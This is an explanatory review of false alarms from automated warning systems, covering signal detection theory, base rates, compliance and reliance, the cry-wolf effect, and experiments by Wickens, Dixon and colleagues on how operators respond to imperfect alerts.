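# False alarms from automated systems and how operators respond to them

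## Why automated warnings are so often false

Automated warning systems alert a person when they detect signs of a dangerous condition. Smoke detectors are one example. Other systems alert air traffic controllers to aircraft on converging paths, or nurses to a change in a patient's heartbeat. Most of these systems leave the response to a person, so they prevent harm only if that person notices the warning and acts on it.

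A false alarm is a warning given when the condition it warns of is absent. In some conflict-detection systems for air traffic control, well over half of all alarms may be false, according to earlier work cited in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007). Poor engineering causes some false alarms, but even a very good detector will produce mostly false warnings if the danger it looks for is rare enough. Designers also deliberately allow more false alarms to avoid misses, which are dangerous conditions for which the system gives no warning.

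A nuisance alarm is technically correct but calls for no action from the person who receives it. An example is a collision warning about a car ahead that is already turning off the road. Lees and Lee make a similar distinction in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (2007). They define false alarms as random activations that match no threat and make no sense to the driver, and "unnecessary alarms" as those that occur in situations the algorithm classes as hazardous but the driver does not. An engineer who counts only the random activations will undercount the useless warnings that drivers experience.

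### Four outcomes and one threshold

On any occasion the danger is either present or absent, and the system either warns or stays silent. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| **System warns** | Hit | False alarm |
| **System is silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

Signal detection theory is the standard mathematics for this table. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) credits a 1966 book by Green and Swets with spreading the theory through psychology. According to the paper, the theory succeeded because it measures how accurate a detector is separately from how readily it gives a warning, and because it applies equally to a person, a machine or the two working together.

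In signal detection theory, a detector combines its sensor readings into a single number, the strength of the evidence for danger. Dangerous occasions tend to produce higher numbers than safe ones, but the two ranges overlap. For example, steam from a shower can affect a smoke detector much as smoke does. The designer therefore picks a threshold, the level of evidence at which the system warns. The hit rate is the share of dangerous occasions on which the system warns, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe occasions on which it warns.

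In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence on safe occasions and the evidence on dangerous ones form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, measures the detector's sensitivity, written d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Sensitivity, d′, depends on the sensors and the algorithm, so moving the threshold does not change it. Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses and more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires a better detector.

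Tornado warnings in the United States are an example of both kinds of change, though human forecasters issue them. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) examines the record from 1986 to 2016. The share of tornadoes with advance warning rose from about a quarter at the start to about two thirds by the early 2000s, while the share of warnings that were false slowly fell. Both errors became less common, as happens when detection improves. In 2012 the share of false warnings dropped again, but so did the share of tornadoes with advance warning, which was around half from 2013 to 2016. Brooks and Correia attribute this to an apparent new emphasis on avoiding false alarms, which amounts to a stricter threshold. They infer this from the record of warnings, and the default duration of a warning also shortened that year, so the threshold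 may not account for the whole change.

### What a rare danger does to the arithmetic

A person who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be true. This is the warning system's positive predictive value, the share of its warnings that are true. It depends on the system's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and also on the base rate, which is how often the dangerous condition is present when the system makes a judgment.

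The derivation takes a few lines. Call the base rate p, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. Out of N occasions, pN are dangerous, and the system warns on HpN of them. The other (1 − p)N are safe, and the system warns on F(1 − p)N of those. True warnings as a share of all warnings are then:

positive predictive value = Hp / (Hp + F(1 − p))

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) computes the value from the same three quantities.

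Suppose danger is present on 1 occasion in 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of dangers and warns on 1% of safe occasions. The table shows its results over 100,000 occasions, 100 of them dangerous. The last column shows results for the same detector, with the same d′ of about 4.65, after its owner raises the threshold.

| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 99% | about 94% |
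| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Hits | 99 | 94 |
| Misses | 1 | 6 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 |
| Correct silences | 98,901 | 99,800 |
| Positive predictive value | about 9% | about 48% |

At the lower threshold, the detector gives 1,098 warnings, of which only 99 are true. It errs on a tiny share of safe occasions, but there are 999 safe occasions for every dangerous one, so false warnings far outnumber true ones. Even at the stricter setting, slightly more than half of the warnings are false. As a rule of thumb, when dangers are rare, most warnings will be false unless the false-alarm rate is lower than the base rate, which is very hard to achieve for a danger that occurs once in a million occasions.

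The detector in the table is also good by practical standards. The simulated cockpit alert that Wickens and Colcombe gave to student pilots had a d′ of only 1.33.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, observed that positive predictive value, the proportion of alarms that are true, is often low even for very sensitive detectors at very strict thresholds. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, argued that collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms would precede a real one, even with good sensors and a low false-alarm rate.

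Rare dangers also distort reliability, another common measure. Reliability is the share of all the system's judgements, both warnings and silences, that are correct. The detector in the table is 99% reliable at the lower threshold and 99.9% at the stricter one. A detector that never gave a warning would also be 99.9% reliable, because there is no danger on 999 occasions out of 1,000.

In 1884, the American forecaster Sergeant John Finley issued twice-daily tornado forecasts for eighteen regions and claimed overall accuracy of more than 95%. A critic replied that anyone could score 98.2% by forecasting no tornado every time. The forecast-verification page *Finley Tornados*, from the Australian weather and climate research body CAWCR, lists 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, mostly because he correctly forecast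 no tornado, but 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were false.

### Why designers set the threshold low

Raising the threshold in the worked example removes about 900 false alarms and adds 5 misses, so the lower threshold is better if a miss does more than about 180 times the harm of a false alarm. Where a miss means a collision and a false alarm means a few seconds of checking, the ratio may be far larger than that. Wickens and Colcombe note that designers typically reason this way. CAWCR makes the same case for human forecasters, arguing that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, can be justified when missing it has serious consequences.

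PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note from the Warning Research Centre at University College London, compares a well-constructed warning to fire insurance, which people don't consider a waste just because their house didn't burn down. On this view, a false alarm is not necessarily a mistake.

Warning earlier also leads to more false alarms. A collision warning is more useful the earlier it comes, but an early warning relies on a guess about where things will be some seconds later. Jones describes this as a fundamental trade-off in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a master's thesis on warnings in cars. Earlier alerts give the driver more room to act but are more often unnecessary, sometimes because the hazard has gone away by itself. Looking further ahead also lowers the detector's sensitivity, so keeping misses low adds still more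 false alarms.

A weakness in the argument for a lower threshold is the assumption that people respond to warnings in the same way whatever the threshold. If they act on all 94 true warnings from the stricter detector but on fewer than 95% of the 99 from the more sensitive one, the lower threshold protects them less, despite its better hit rate. Wickens and Colcombe cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, which found that a person and an alarm together may do better than the person alone only when false alarms are relatively few. In Wickens and Colcombe's view, designers do not always realise this.

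### One abbreviation for two quantities

The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of safe occasions. Dividing false alarms by the number of warnings instead gives the share of warnings that are false, which equals one minus the positive predictive value. Meteorologists call this share the false alarm ratio, and both terms are abbreviated FAR. Finley's forecasts had a false-alarm rate of 2.6% and a false alarm ratio of 72%.

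Specialists confuse the false alarm ratio with the false alarm rate. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007), in *False Alarms and Close Calls*, gave the national "false alarm rate" for tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76 and explained that only one warning in four came true, which describes the ratio. Their *Corrigendum* (2009) corrected the error and reported a survey of 26 articles that used the terms in American Meteorological Society journals between 2001 and 2007. Ten of them used the terms inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The Japan Meteorological Agency (2019) defines the ratio in the accepted way but notes that the denominator is sometimes the total number of events, which gives a third quantity with the same name.

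Research on automation also uses "false alarm rate" in more than one sense. Wickens and Colcombe write that a low base rate of dangerous events will raise the false alarm rate. They seem to mean the share of warnings that are false, because the false alarm rate in the strict sense is the share of safe occasions that trigger a warning, which does not depend on how many dangerous occasions there are.

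People surely use "false-alarm rate" to mean the share of warnings that are false partly because that share is what the person hearing the alarm cares about. The share is also easier to calculate from a log of warnings, whereas the actual false-alarm rate requires a count of safe occasions, and it is hard to say how many of those a quiet night contains.

Confusing the false-alarm rate with the share of warnings that are false can reverse a comparison between systems. In one of Wickens and Colcombe's conditions, the automated alert had a false-alarm rate of 47%, but only 16 of its 58 warnings were false, because more than half of the aircraft in the simulation were on a conflicting course. The detector in the worked example has a false-alarm rate of 1%, yet 91% of its warnings are false. Anyone applying a laboratory result in the field therefore needs to check the base rate first.

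### Compliance and reliance

People respond to an alarm system's silence as well as to its warnings. Joachim Meyer raised the possibility of separate names for the two responses in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), then proposed them in a fuller analysis in 2004. Compliance means doing what a warning directs, and reliance means attending to other work while the system is silent, on the assumption that all is well.

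As Wiczorek and colleagues summarise the 2004 analysis, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, because that is all that matters once an alarm has sounded. Reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct. For a rational operator the two are independent, so someone could sensibly doubt every alarm from a system and still trust its silence completely. That would be the right response to the detector in the worked example at its lower threshold, where 10 of every 11 warnings are false but only 1 silence in nearly 99,000 misses a danger.

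Lowering the threshold therefore gives operators more reason to rely on silence and less reason to comply with alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Wickens and Colcombe point out that the effect of a lower threshold on an operator's other work is hard to predict, because fewer misses mean less need to check the raw data, but more alarms interrupt that other work. Experiments have since found that people do not keep compliance and reliance as separate as this reasoning requires.

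### The cry-wolf effect and four possible causes

The cry-wolf effect is a slower or missing response to true warnings, caused by earlier false ones. Researchers commonly credit the idea to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whose book on the psychology of false alarms, *Cry Wolf* (1984), has chapters on the pacing of warnings, protective behaviour under time pressure and attempts to restore credibility. Drawing on Breznitz, PrepareCenter notes that people who respond to a false alarm can feel foolish afterwards for having believed it.

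It is still disputed how much false alarms reduce the general public's willingness to respond to warnings. A paper by Barnes and colleagues set out to question the conventional wisdom that they do, but PrepareCenter cites the same paper for the claim that people take less protective action over time against hazards with a high share of false warnings.

Alarm fatigue is a broader term for any decline in response among people exposed to many warnings, so it can occur even when every warning is true. Disuse, a still broader term, means ignoring or switching off an automated system that could have helped. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished it from misuse, which is relying on automation too much. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that this often happens because whoever balanced false alarms against misses did not consider the base rate.

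When someone fails to answer a true alarm, at least four explanations are possible, and they call for different remedies.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. It can happen without people judging whether an alarm is true. If habituation is why operators respond less, their response depends on how often they hear the alarm, and true alarms weaken it as well as false ones. A new sound should restore some of the response.

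Operators who lose trust in a system come to believe that its warnings are usually false, and they may be right, as when 10 warnings in 11 are false. If this belief determines how they respond, their response should follow the positive predictive value regardless of the number of alarms. A new sound should then make no lasting difference, but information might. According to PrepareCenter, people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning. An explanation cannot change how many times a siren has sounded, so this finding supports belief over habituation as the cause. But it concerns warnings to the public, who hear a siren far less often than a nurse hears a monitor.

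Overloaded operators can fail to respond to alarms even when none are false. A person with five urgent tasks and three alarms sounding will leave something undone, however much they trust the system. These failures should be more common in busy periods and less common when staffing improves, even if the alarms don't change.

People may also deliberately ignore an alarm that they accept could be true and have time to check, because they judge that checking isn't worth the effort. At the lower threshold in the worked example, it takes about 11 checks to find one danger. If each check is a glance at a screen, almost anyone would make it. If each one means halting a production line, and a colleague or a second safety system will probably catch a real problem anyway, waiting may seem reasonable. This is hard to distinguish from lost trust, because both depend partly on how likely people think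 the alarm is to be true. An experimenter can separate them by changing how much effort or disruption a response involves while keeping the alarms the same. That is rarely possible outside the laboratory, and an accident report that records only that an alarm sounded and nobody acted is consistent with all four explanations.

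## Experiments by Wickens and colleagues on false alarms and misses

Christopher Wickens, a psychologist then at the University of Illinois, led a series of experiments in the 2000s that compared warning systems prone to false alarms with warning systems prone to misses. Like pilots, the participants had other work to do while the system monitored for problems. A warning system's main benefit is that it frees attention for other work, which an experiment with a single task can't measure.

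A second task also lets an experimenter measure compliance and reliance separately. Slow or missing responses to alarms indicate low compliance, and poor performance on the second task while the alarm is silent indicates low reliance. If Meyer's analysis of rational operators also applies to real people, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

### Simulated drone flights

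For a 2006 article, Stephen Dixon and Wickens had pilots fly a simulated drone through a series of waypoints while looking for targets on the ground. The pilots also had to notice failures on four gauges, with help from an automated monitor that sounded an alert for apparent failures. The gauges had green and red zones, so checking one took only a glance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, write that extra misses affected only reliance, while extra false alarms seemed to affect both compliance and reliance. The measures of the pilots' other work were too coarse for strong statistical evidence of this pattern.

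Before that article came out, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, repeated part of the experiment with an eye tracker. Thirty-nine student pilots, divided into four groups, each encountered ten gauge failures during their missions. Each failure lasted 30 seconds, after which a red flash and a loud alarm alerted pilots who had missed it. One group had no monitor and another had a perfect one. The third group's monitor made three false alarms and one miss, and the fourth group's made three misses and one false alarm.

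Wickens and colleagues call both faulty monitors 60% reliable, apparently because they count the four errors relative to the ten failures. This calculation leaves out all the time the monitors were correctly silent, so the figure isn't comparable with reliability measured as the share of all judgements that are correct.

Some failures came while the pilot was simply steering (low workload), and others while the pilot was zooming in on a target (high workload).

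| | No monitor | Perfect | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Delay before first look at gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
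| Share of gaze on gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

Under high workload, pilots with the false-alarm-prone monitor caught fewer than half of the failures, even though it signaled nearly all of them. Pilots with no monitor caught 92%. Neither workload nor false alarms alone can explain this. Pilots with the perfect monitor were just as busy and caught every failure, and so did pilots with the false-alarm-prone monitor when they had less to do. These pilots seem to have put off checking alarms when checking meant interrupting another task, which fits either lost trust in the monitor or a deliberate judgment that checking wasn't worth the interruption.

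Eye tracking showed that much of the delay came before pilots looked at the gauges. After an alert, pilots with the false-alarm-prone monitor took 16 seconds to look at them, about as long as pilots with no alert at all. Wickens and colleagues estimate that the alerted pilots then spent another 7.5 seconds checking that the alert was true before they responded. That estimate is shaky because it comes from subtracting one average from another. The same subtraction for the unaided group gives a negative number (they responded after 11.5 seconds but first looked after 19), so that group's two averages can't cover the same failures.

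The time pilots spend looking at the gauges while the monitor is silent indicates how much they rely on it. Pilots with the miss-prone monitor looked at the gauges more than pilots with no monitor, but were no better at detecting failures. Meyer's analysis predicts that operators will check for themselves when they can't trust a monitor's silence, though perhaps not quite this much. Unexpectedly, pilots with the false-alarm-prone monitor looked at the gauges about twice as much as pilots with the perfect monitor, and no less than pilots with no monitor. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms had made these pilots suspicious of the whole system.

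Each pilot encountered only ten failures, so the percentages are based on small numbers. The false-alarm-prone monitor gave only three false alarms in the session, so pilots had little experience from which to develop distrust. But the experimenters had told each group which kind of error to expect, and this probably caused some of the distrust.

### Two aids with the same reliability

Dixon and colleagues designed their experiment to give participants far more errors to react to and to measure the other task continuously. They published it first as a technical report and then in the journal *Human Factors* in 2007.

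Thirty-two undergraduates used a joystick to keep a drifting ball away from the edges of a box. Below the box was a gauge, and participants had to press a key as soon as its value left a permitted range. Reading the gauge took some effort because a bar showed thousands, a needle showed hundreds, and two numbers above them gave the ideal value and the permitted deviation, for example 5,500 plus or minus 800. Both numbers changed with every trial.

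Each trial lasted 30 seconds. On half of the trials the gauge went out of range, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, and it stayed out until the participant pressed the key or the trial ended. A green or red flash then showed whether the participant had been right. Participants completed 20 practice trials and then 80 scored trials, 40 with a failure and 40 without.

One group worked unaided. The other three had an automated aid that spoke the word "one" in a synthesised voice when it detected a failure. The experimenters told participants whether their aid was perfect and, if it wasn't, whether its errors would be false alarms or misses.

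| | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Misses | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| False alarms | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Correct silences | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Reliability | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Alarms that were true | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Silences that were correct | 100% | 100% | 56% |

Each faulty aid made 48 correct judgements out of 80. The false-alarm-prone aid had 40 hits and 8 correct silences, and the miss-prone aid had 8 hits and 40 correct silences. Because both aids made the same number of errors, any difference between the groups should come from the kind of error.

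| | No aid | Perfect | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response time to failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Participants' sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Agreed with true alarms | | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with false alarms | | | 35% | |
| Agreed with correct silences | | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with misses | | | | 5% |

Compared with having no aid, the false-alarm-prone aid more than doubled the time participants took to report a failure and made them less able to tell a failure from normal operation. Participants with the miss-prone aid did about as well on the gauge as unaided participants, with no statistically significant difference in speed or sensitivity. They caught 95% of the failures that their aid missed, evidently because they kept reading the gauge themselves.

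When the miss-prone aid did sound, its users responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as users of the perfect aid. They knew that its alarms were always true, and 32 misses did nothing to their compliance. Users of the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds in the same analysis of true alarms. (That aid sounded at every failure, so this figure ought to match the 1.91 seconds in the table. Dixon and colleagues don't explain the gap.)

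Participants still agreed with 93% of true alarms from the false-alarm-prone aid. Dixon and colleagues conclude that they agreed only after checking the gauge, which explains why they were slow. Participants agreed with only about a third of the false alarms, which supports this conclusion, because they would have agreed with all of them if they had simply pressed the key whenever the voice spoke.

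Most of the lost accuracy came from false alarms that participants believed. At the rates in the table, a typical participant with the false-alarm-prone aid ignored about 3 of the 40 true alarms and accepted about 11 of the 32 false ones. Participants may have accepted false alarms because the gauge was hard to read and the voice influenced their decision. Since they rarely ignored true alarms, the cry-wolf effect in this experiment appeared mainly in how quickly they responded.

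Participants were also much better detectors than the aids. Their unaided d′ was 3.03, while each faulty aid's d′ was about 1.4 if the aids' perfect scores are adjusted the way Dixon and colleagues adjusted participants' perfect scores. Neither aid could help much with the gauge task except by letting participants look away from it.

### Tracking during the silences

The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users had no reason to look at the gauge until they heard the voice alarm. Dixon and colleagues tested whether they looked anyway by measuring tracking error only in the opening seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. The error averaged 243 for the false-alarm-prone group and 182 for the miss-prone group. The technical report's means for the other two groups contradict its text, but both are well below 182.

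Tracking was significantly worse with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the perfect aid, even on trials where nothing failed and the aid never sounded. Dixon and colleagues take this as evidence that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance. The difference between the two faulty aids (243 against 182) was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that false alarms harm a person's other work more than misses do. The evidence that false alarms are worse overall comes from the gauge task.

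Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations for the poor tracking. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 trials and the miss-prone aid on only 8, and frequent sounds may themselves disrupt attention. False alarms are also more conspicuous than misses, because someone who checks a false alarm sees the error at once, whereas a miss may go unnoticed until the trial ends. Conspicuous errors might lower a person's opinion of the whole aid, so that they no longer distinguish what it does well from what it does badly.

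Another possibility is that participants looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm. Dixon and colleagues doubt this, because preparation should have made decisions faster and these participants were slow. The objection isn't decisive, since people who prepare for a decision may still take longer than people with a perfect aid, who have no decision to make. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on nine trials out of ten, always within 12 seconds of the start, and nearly half of its alarms were false. Participants who expected to have to check a difficult gauge within seconds had good reason to read it early. If that is why they looked early, their poor tracking is weak evidence about whether they trusted the aid when it was silent, because it was rarely silent for long.

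Each group had about eight people, and the researchers dropped one from the miss-prone group for unusually poor tracking. With groups this small, an effect has to be large to reach significance, so comparisons that found "no difference" are weak evidence that none exists. The aids were only 60% reliable, and Wickens and Dixon separately estimated that automated aids stop being useful below roughly 70%. The participants were students who met a failure on every second trial. Wickens later looked for a cry-wolf effect among working air traffic controllers.

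### A traffic alert with more false alarms and better results

Wickens and Colcombe found nearly the opposite in their simulated cockpit. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, which stood in for flying the aircraft, while watching a small map of surrounding traffic in the corner of the screen. A new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds. Pilots had to click on any that would pass within about 3 miles of their own and choose a direction to reroute it. An alert pointed out predicted conflicts with either a coloured border around the map or a spoken warning.

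Twelve pilots used an alert with a neutral threshold, and in a second experiment twelve others used one with a lower threshold. The counts are for the ordinary two-state alert, which either warned or gave no warning. The bottom two rows are averages over all the kinds of alert the pilots used.

| | Neutral threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 36 | 42 |
| Misses | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
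| Correct silences | 24 | 18 |
| Reliability | 75% | 75% |
| Alarms that were true | 78% | 72% |
| Pilots' sensitivity (d′) | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Tracking error | 273.7 | 244.7 |

Pilots with the lower threshold were far more accurate at spotting conflicts and also flew better. The improvement in flying fits Meyer's analysis, because an alert that misses fewer conflicts gives pilots less reason to keep checking the map. Wickens and Colcombe acknowledge that the improvement in accuracy is harder to explain. The lower-threshold alert was slightly more sensitive (a d′ of 1.54 against 1.33), but the difference is small compared with the pilots' gain in accuracy.

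They suggest that distrust may have helped, because pilots who hesitate before answering an alert see more of the other aircraft's path and can judge it better. Waiting offered no such benefit in the gauge experiment, because a failed gauge stayed out of range. But the pilots didn't hesitate much. Mean response times in the two experiments, 9.49 and 8.86 seconds, did not differ significantly. The lower threshold slowed pilots by about a second when tracking was easy, and there was weaker evidence of slowing with graded alerts. A delay confined to some conditions can't account for such a large gain overall.

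The evidence that compliance fell as false alarms increased is thinner than Wickens and Colcombe's abstract implies. They tested compliance and reliance directly by comparing response times on conflicts the alert caught with those on conflicts it missed. With the two-state alert, both compliance and reliance rose at the lower threshold. It's also odd that the slowing appeared when tracking was easy, since the drone pilots neglected alarms only when they were busy.

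Part of the disagreement with Dixon and colleagues probably comes from differences in how often the warnings were false. Wickens and Colcombe's lower threshold produced four false alarms for every miss, and 72% of its warnings were true. The false-alarm-prone aid in the gauge experiment gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and only 56% of its warnings were true. The studies also made different comparisons. Wickens and Colcombe compared the lower threshold with a neutral alert, which they call "miss-prone" although it made equal numbers of misses and false alarms. They had no group without an alert, so their results can't show whether either alert was better than none. They also advise against extending their conclusion to systems where fewer than half of the warnings are true.

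Wickens and Colcombe also did not assign pilots at random to the two thresholds. The comparison is between two experiments with separate groups of twelve pilots, whom they describe as similar in experience. An unnoticed difference between the groups, or between the two runs, could have contributed to the gain in accuracy.

A dissertation that Wickens supervised casts further doubt on the result. In *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids Into Multi-Task Situations*, Colcombe (2006) ran four experiments with the same type of traffic display. She reported that alerts with more false alarms increased tracking error, the reverse of the 2007 finding, and worsened performance on a memory task. The 2007 article doesn't cite the dissertation or discuss the conflict.

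The form of the alert may matter. At the neutral threshold, pilots tracked equally well with spoken and visual alerts. At the lower threshold, tracking error was 250 with spoken alerts and 239 with visual ones, a difference just short of significance, and the benefit of the lower threshold was significantly larger for visual alerts. Spoken alerts seem to pull attention away from tracking, and a lower threshold produces more of them. This supports the idea that part of the harm in the gauge experiment, where every alarm was spoken, came from the number of interruptions rather than lost trust.

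### Graded alerts

An ordinary alert uses the same signal for a near-certain danger and a borderline one. A graded alert, which researchers also call a likelihood alert, has at least one intermediate level that means "maybe". In principle, this lets a busy operator postpone responding to doubtful warnings and interrupt other work only for near-certain ones, so the designer could keep a low threshold with less disruption from false alarms.

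Some earlier studies had found benefits from graded alerts. Wickens and Colcombe describe a 1988 study by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz in which graded alerts improved how people handled the alerts when a simultaneous tracking task was difficult, but made no difference to the tracking. St. John and Manes found in 2002 that graded visual cues improved accuracy in a search task, but their participants had no other task to do at the same time.

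Wickens and Colcombe gave each pilot one session with a two-state alert and one with a graded alert. In the graded version, the border turned amber or a voice said "traffic traffic" when another aircraft would pass about 3 or 4 miles away, close to the limit that defined a conflict. For clearer conflicts, the border turned red or the voice said "conflict conflict".

The graded alert gave no general benefit. At the neutral threshold it made tracking worse (an error of 282 against 265), especially when the alert was visual. It helped pilots respond faster when tracking was easy but slowed them down when tracking was hard, which is when it should have been most useful. At the lower threshold it made pilots less accurate when tracking was hard. This may be because pilots had to interpret a third category when they had the least attention to spare. Colcombe's dissertation likewise found that graded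 alerts did not offset the harm from a lower threshold.

This was not a very strong test of the idea, though. A graded alert can help only if its top level is noticeably more reliable than an ordinary alarm. By Wickens and Colcombe's event counts, 81% of red warnings at the neutral threshold were true, compared with 78% of warnings from the two-state alert. At the lower threshold the figures were 71% and 72%. About half of the amber warnings were true in both experiments. A pilot who attended only to red warnings would have been hardly more certain that a warning was true, and would have ignored amber warnings of ten true conflicts. So the experiments are better evidence against this particular graded alert than against graded alerts in general.

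### Whether compliance and reliance are independent

If false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance, a designer who lowers the alarm threshold may slow people's responses to alarms without freeing any attention for their other work.

Researchers disagree about whether the 2006 drone article shows that compliance and reliance are independent. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, list it and Wickens and Colcombe's experiments as support for independence, and the gauge experiment as evidence against it. Dixon and colleagues, who include both of the drone article's authors, saw that article as an early hint that the two are not independent.

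The gauge experiment was also hard to interpret because the false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure and the miss-prone aid never gave a false alarm. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that this might have produced the lopsided pattern, so they tested cues that made both kinds of error.

Sixty students looked at blurred grids of nine digits and decided whether a 3 was among them, a stand-in for finding a weapon in an X-rayed bag. Before each image, a red cue indicated a threat or a green cue indicated none. In two of the four groups, 90% of green cues were correct, and either 75% or 95% of red cues were correct. In the other two groups, 90% of red cues were correct, and either 75% or 95% of green cues were correct. All the students also did some blocks of trials without cues.

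The uncued blocks allowed Wiczorek and colleagues to measure how far each cue shifted a person's own threshold for declaring a threat. In signal detection theory that threshold is:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The rates here are the participant's own. A person with a higher c needs more evidence before declaring a threat. The two measures are then:

compliance = c without cues − c after a red cue

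reliance = c after a green cue − c without cues

Compliance is positive when a participant becomes more willing to declare a threat after a red cue, and reliance is positive when a participant becomes less willing to declare one after a green cue. A participant who ignores the cues scores zero on both.

The accuracy of green cues made no detectable difference to compliance, but the accuracy of red cues strongly affected reliance. When 95% of red cues were correct, participants relied on the green cues. When only 75% were correct, they showed no reliance, even though 90% of green cues were correct in both groups. The asymmetry therefore appeared even when neither type of cue was always correct.

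In the gauge experiment, doubting the faulty aids made sense because unaided participants had done better than the aids. In the digit experiment, the cues were better than the people, so distrusting them lowered performance. Participants would have had a d′ of 1.93 if they had copied the weaker cues and 3.03 if they had copied the stronger ones. When they saw both cue and image, they averaged at most 1.64 with the weaker cues and 2.39 with the stronger ones.

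The digit experiment also weakens one explanation for the pattern. Rice and McCarley had proposed in 2011, after similar findings of their own, that false alarms do more damage because people notice them more. But Wiczorek and colleagues showed a cue on every trial and told participants after each one whether they had been right, so misses were as visible as false alarms. People may still pay more attention to alarms than to silences for some other reason. Wiczorek and colleagues also suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss themselves than a false alarm, in which case any doubt about a system would make them reluctant to trust it when it indicates that nothing is wrong.

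Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, cite other evidence that people use false-alarm-prone aids less even when false alarms and misses look alike. They tested whether this might be because people prefer an aid whose threshold resembles their own, and found no such tendency.

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, reported the same asymmetry in participants' thresholds and response times. This is not independent confirmation, because the same three researchers used the same sort of task. The asymmetry did not appear in participants' subjective estimates, where the accuracy of red cues had no significant effect on confidence in green ones, or vice versa. People apparently judged the two cues separately when asked, but let doubts about one affect how they used the other.

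Meyer and colleagues conclude that compliance and reliance are "separate, but related, forms of trust". *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, a later article in *Human Factors*, disputes that both are forms of trust. Its statistical analysis indicated that false alarms lowered compliance by lowering trust, while misses lowered reliance in some other way. For example, a person who knows that a monitor misses things may schedule regular checks without any particular feeling about it.

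Wiczorek and colleagues mention a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, whereas compliance fell only after a larger drop in the share of true alarms. This result conflicts with the claim that false alarms are more harmful than misses. It is compatible with the view that reliance is fragile and that errors of either kind can destroy it, which is roughly what Wiczorek and colleagues conclude.

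Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that their gauge experiment can't rule out a single underlying process, even though false alarms affected both responses while misses affected only reliance. Perhaps people have one overall level of trust, and reliance is the more sensitive indicator of it.

Whether people can check an alarm may matter more for compliance than any of this. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 256 participants, varying the share of true alarms from 10% to 90%. When participants couldn't check the alarms and half or fewer were true, most left a significant number unanswered. When they could check the alarms against other data, this cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically. Making the checks more laborious didn't bring the effect back, although workload from other tasks did make a difference. These findings help reconcile the earlier experiments. Participants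 in the gauge experiment could check every alarm and had at least 18 seconds to do so, and they answered nearly all the true ones. The drone pilots could also check, but under high workload they often didn't.

### Distrust that spreads between alarms

The experiments described so far mostly looked at how people respond to one faulty aid. A real cockpit has many aids, some much better than others. Dixon and colleagues suggested that conspicuous false alarms lower a person's general opinion of an aid, including how much they trust it when it is silent. False alarms from one aid might also lower a person's opinion of the others on the panel, unless people judge each alarm by its own record.

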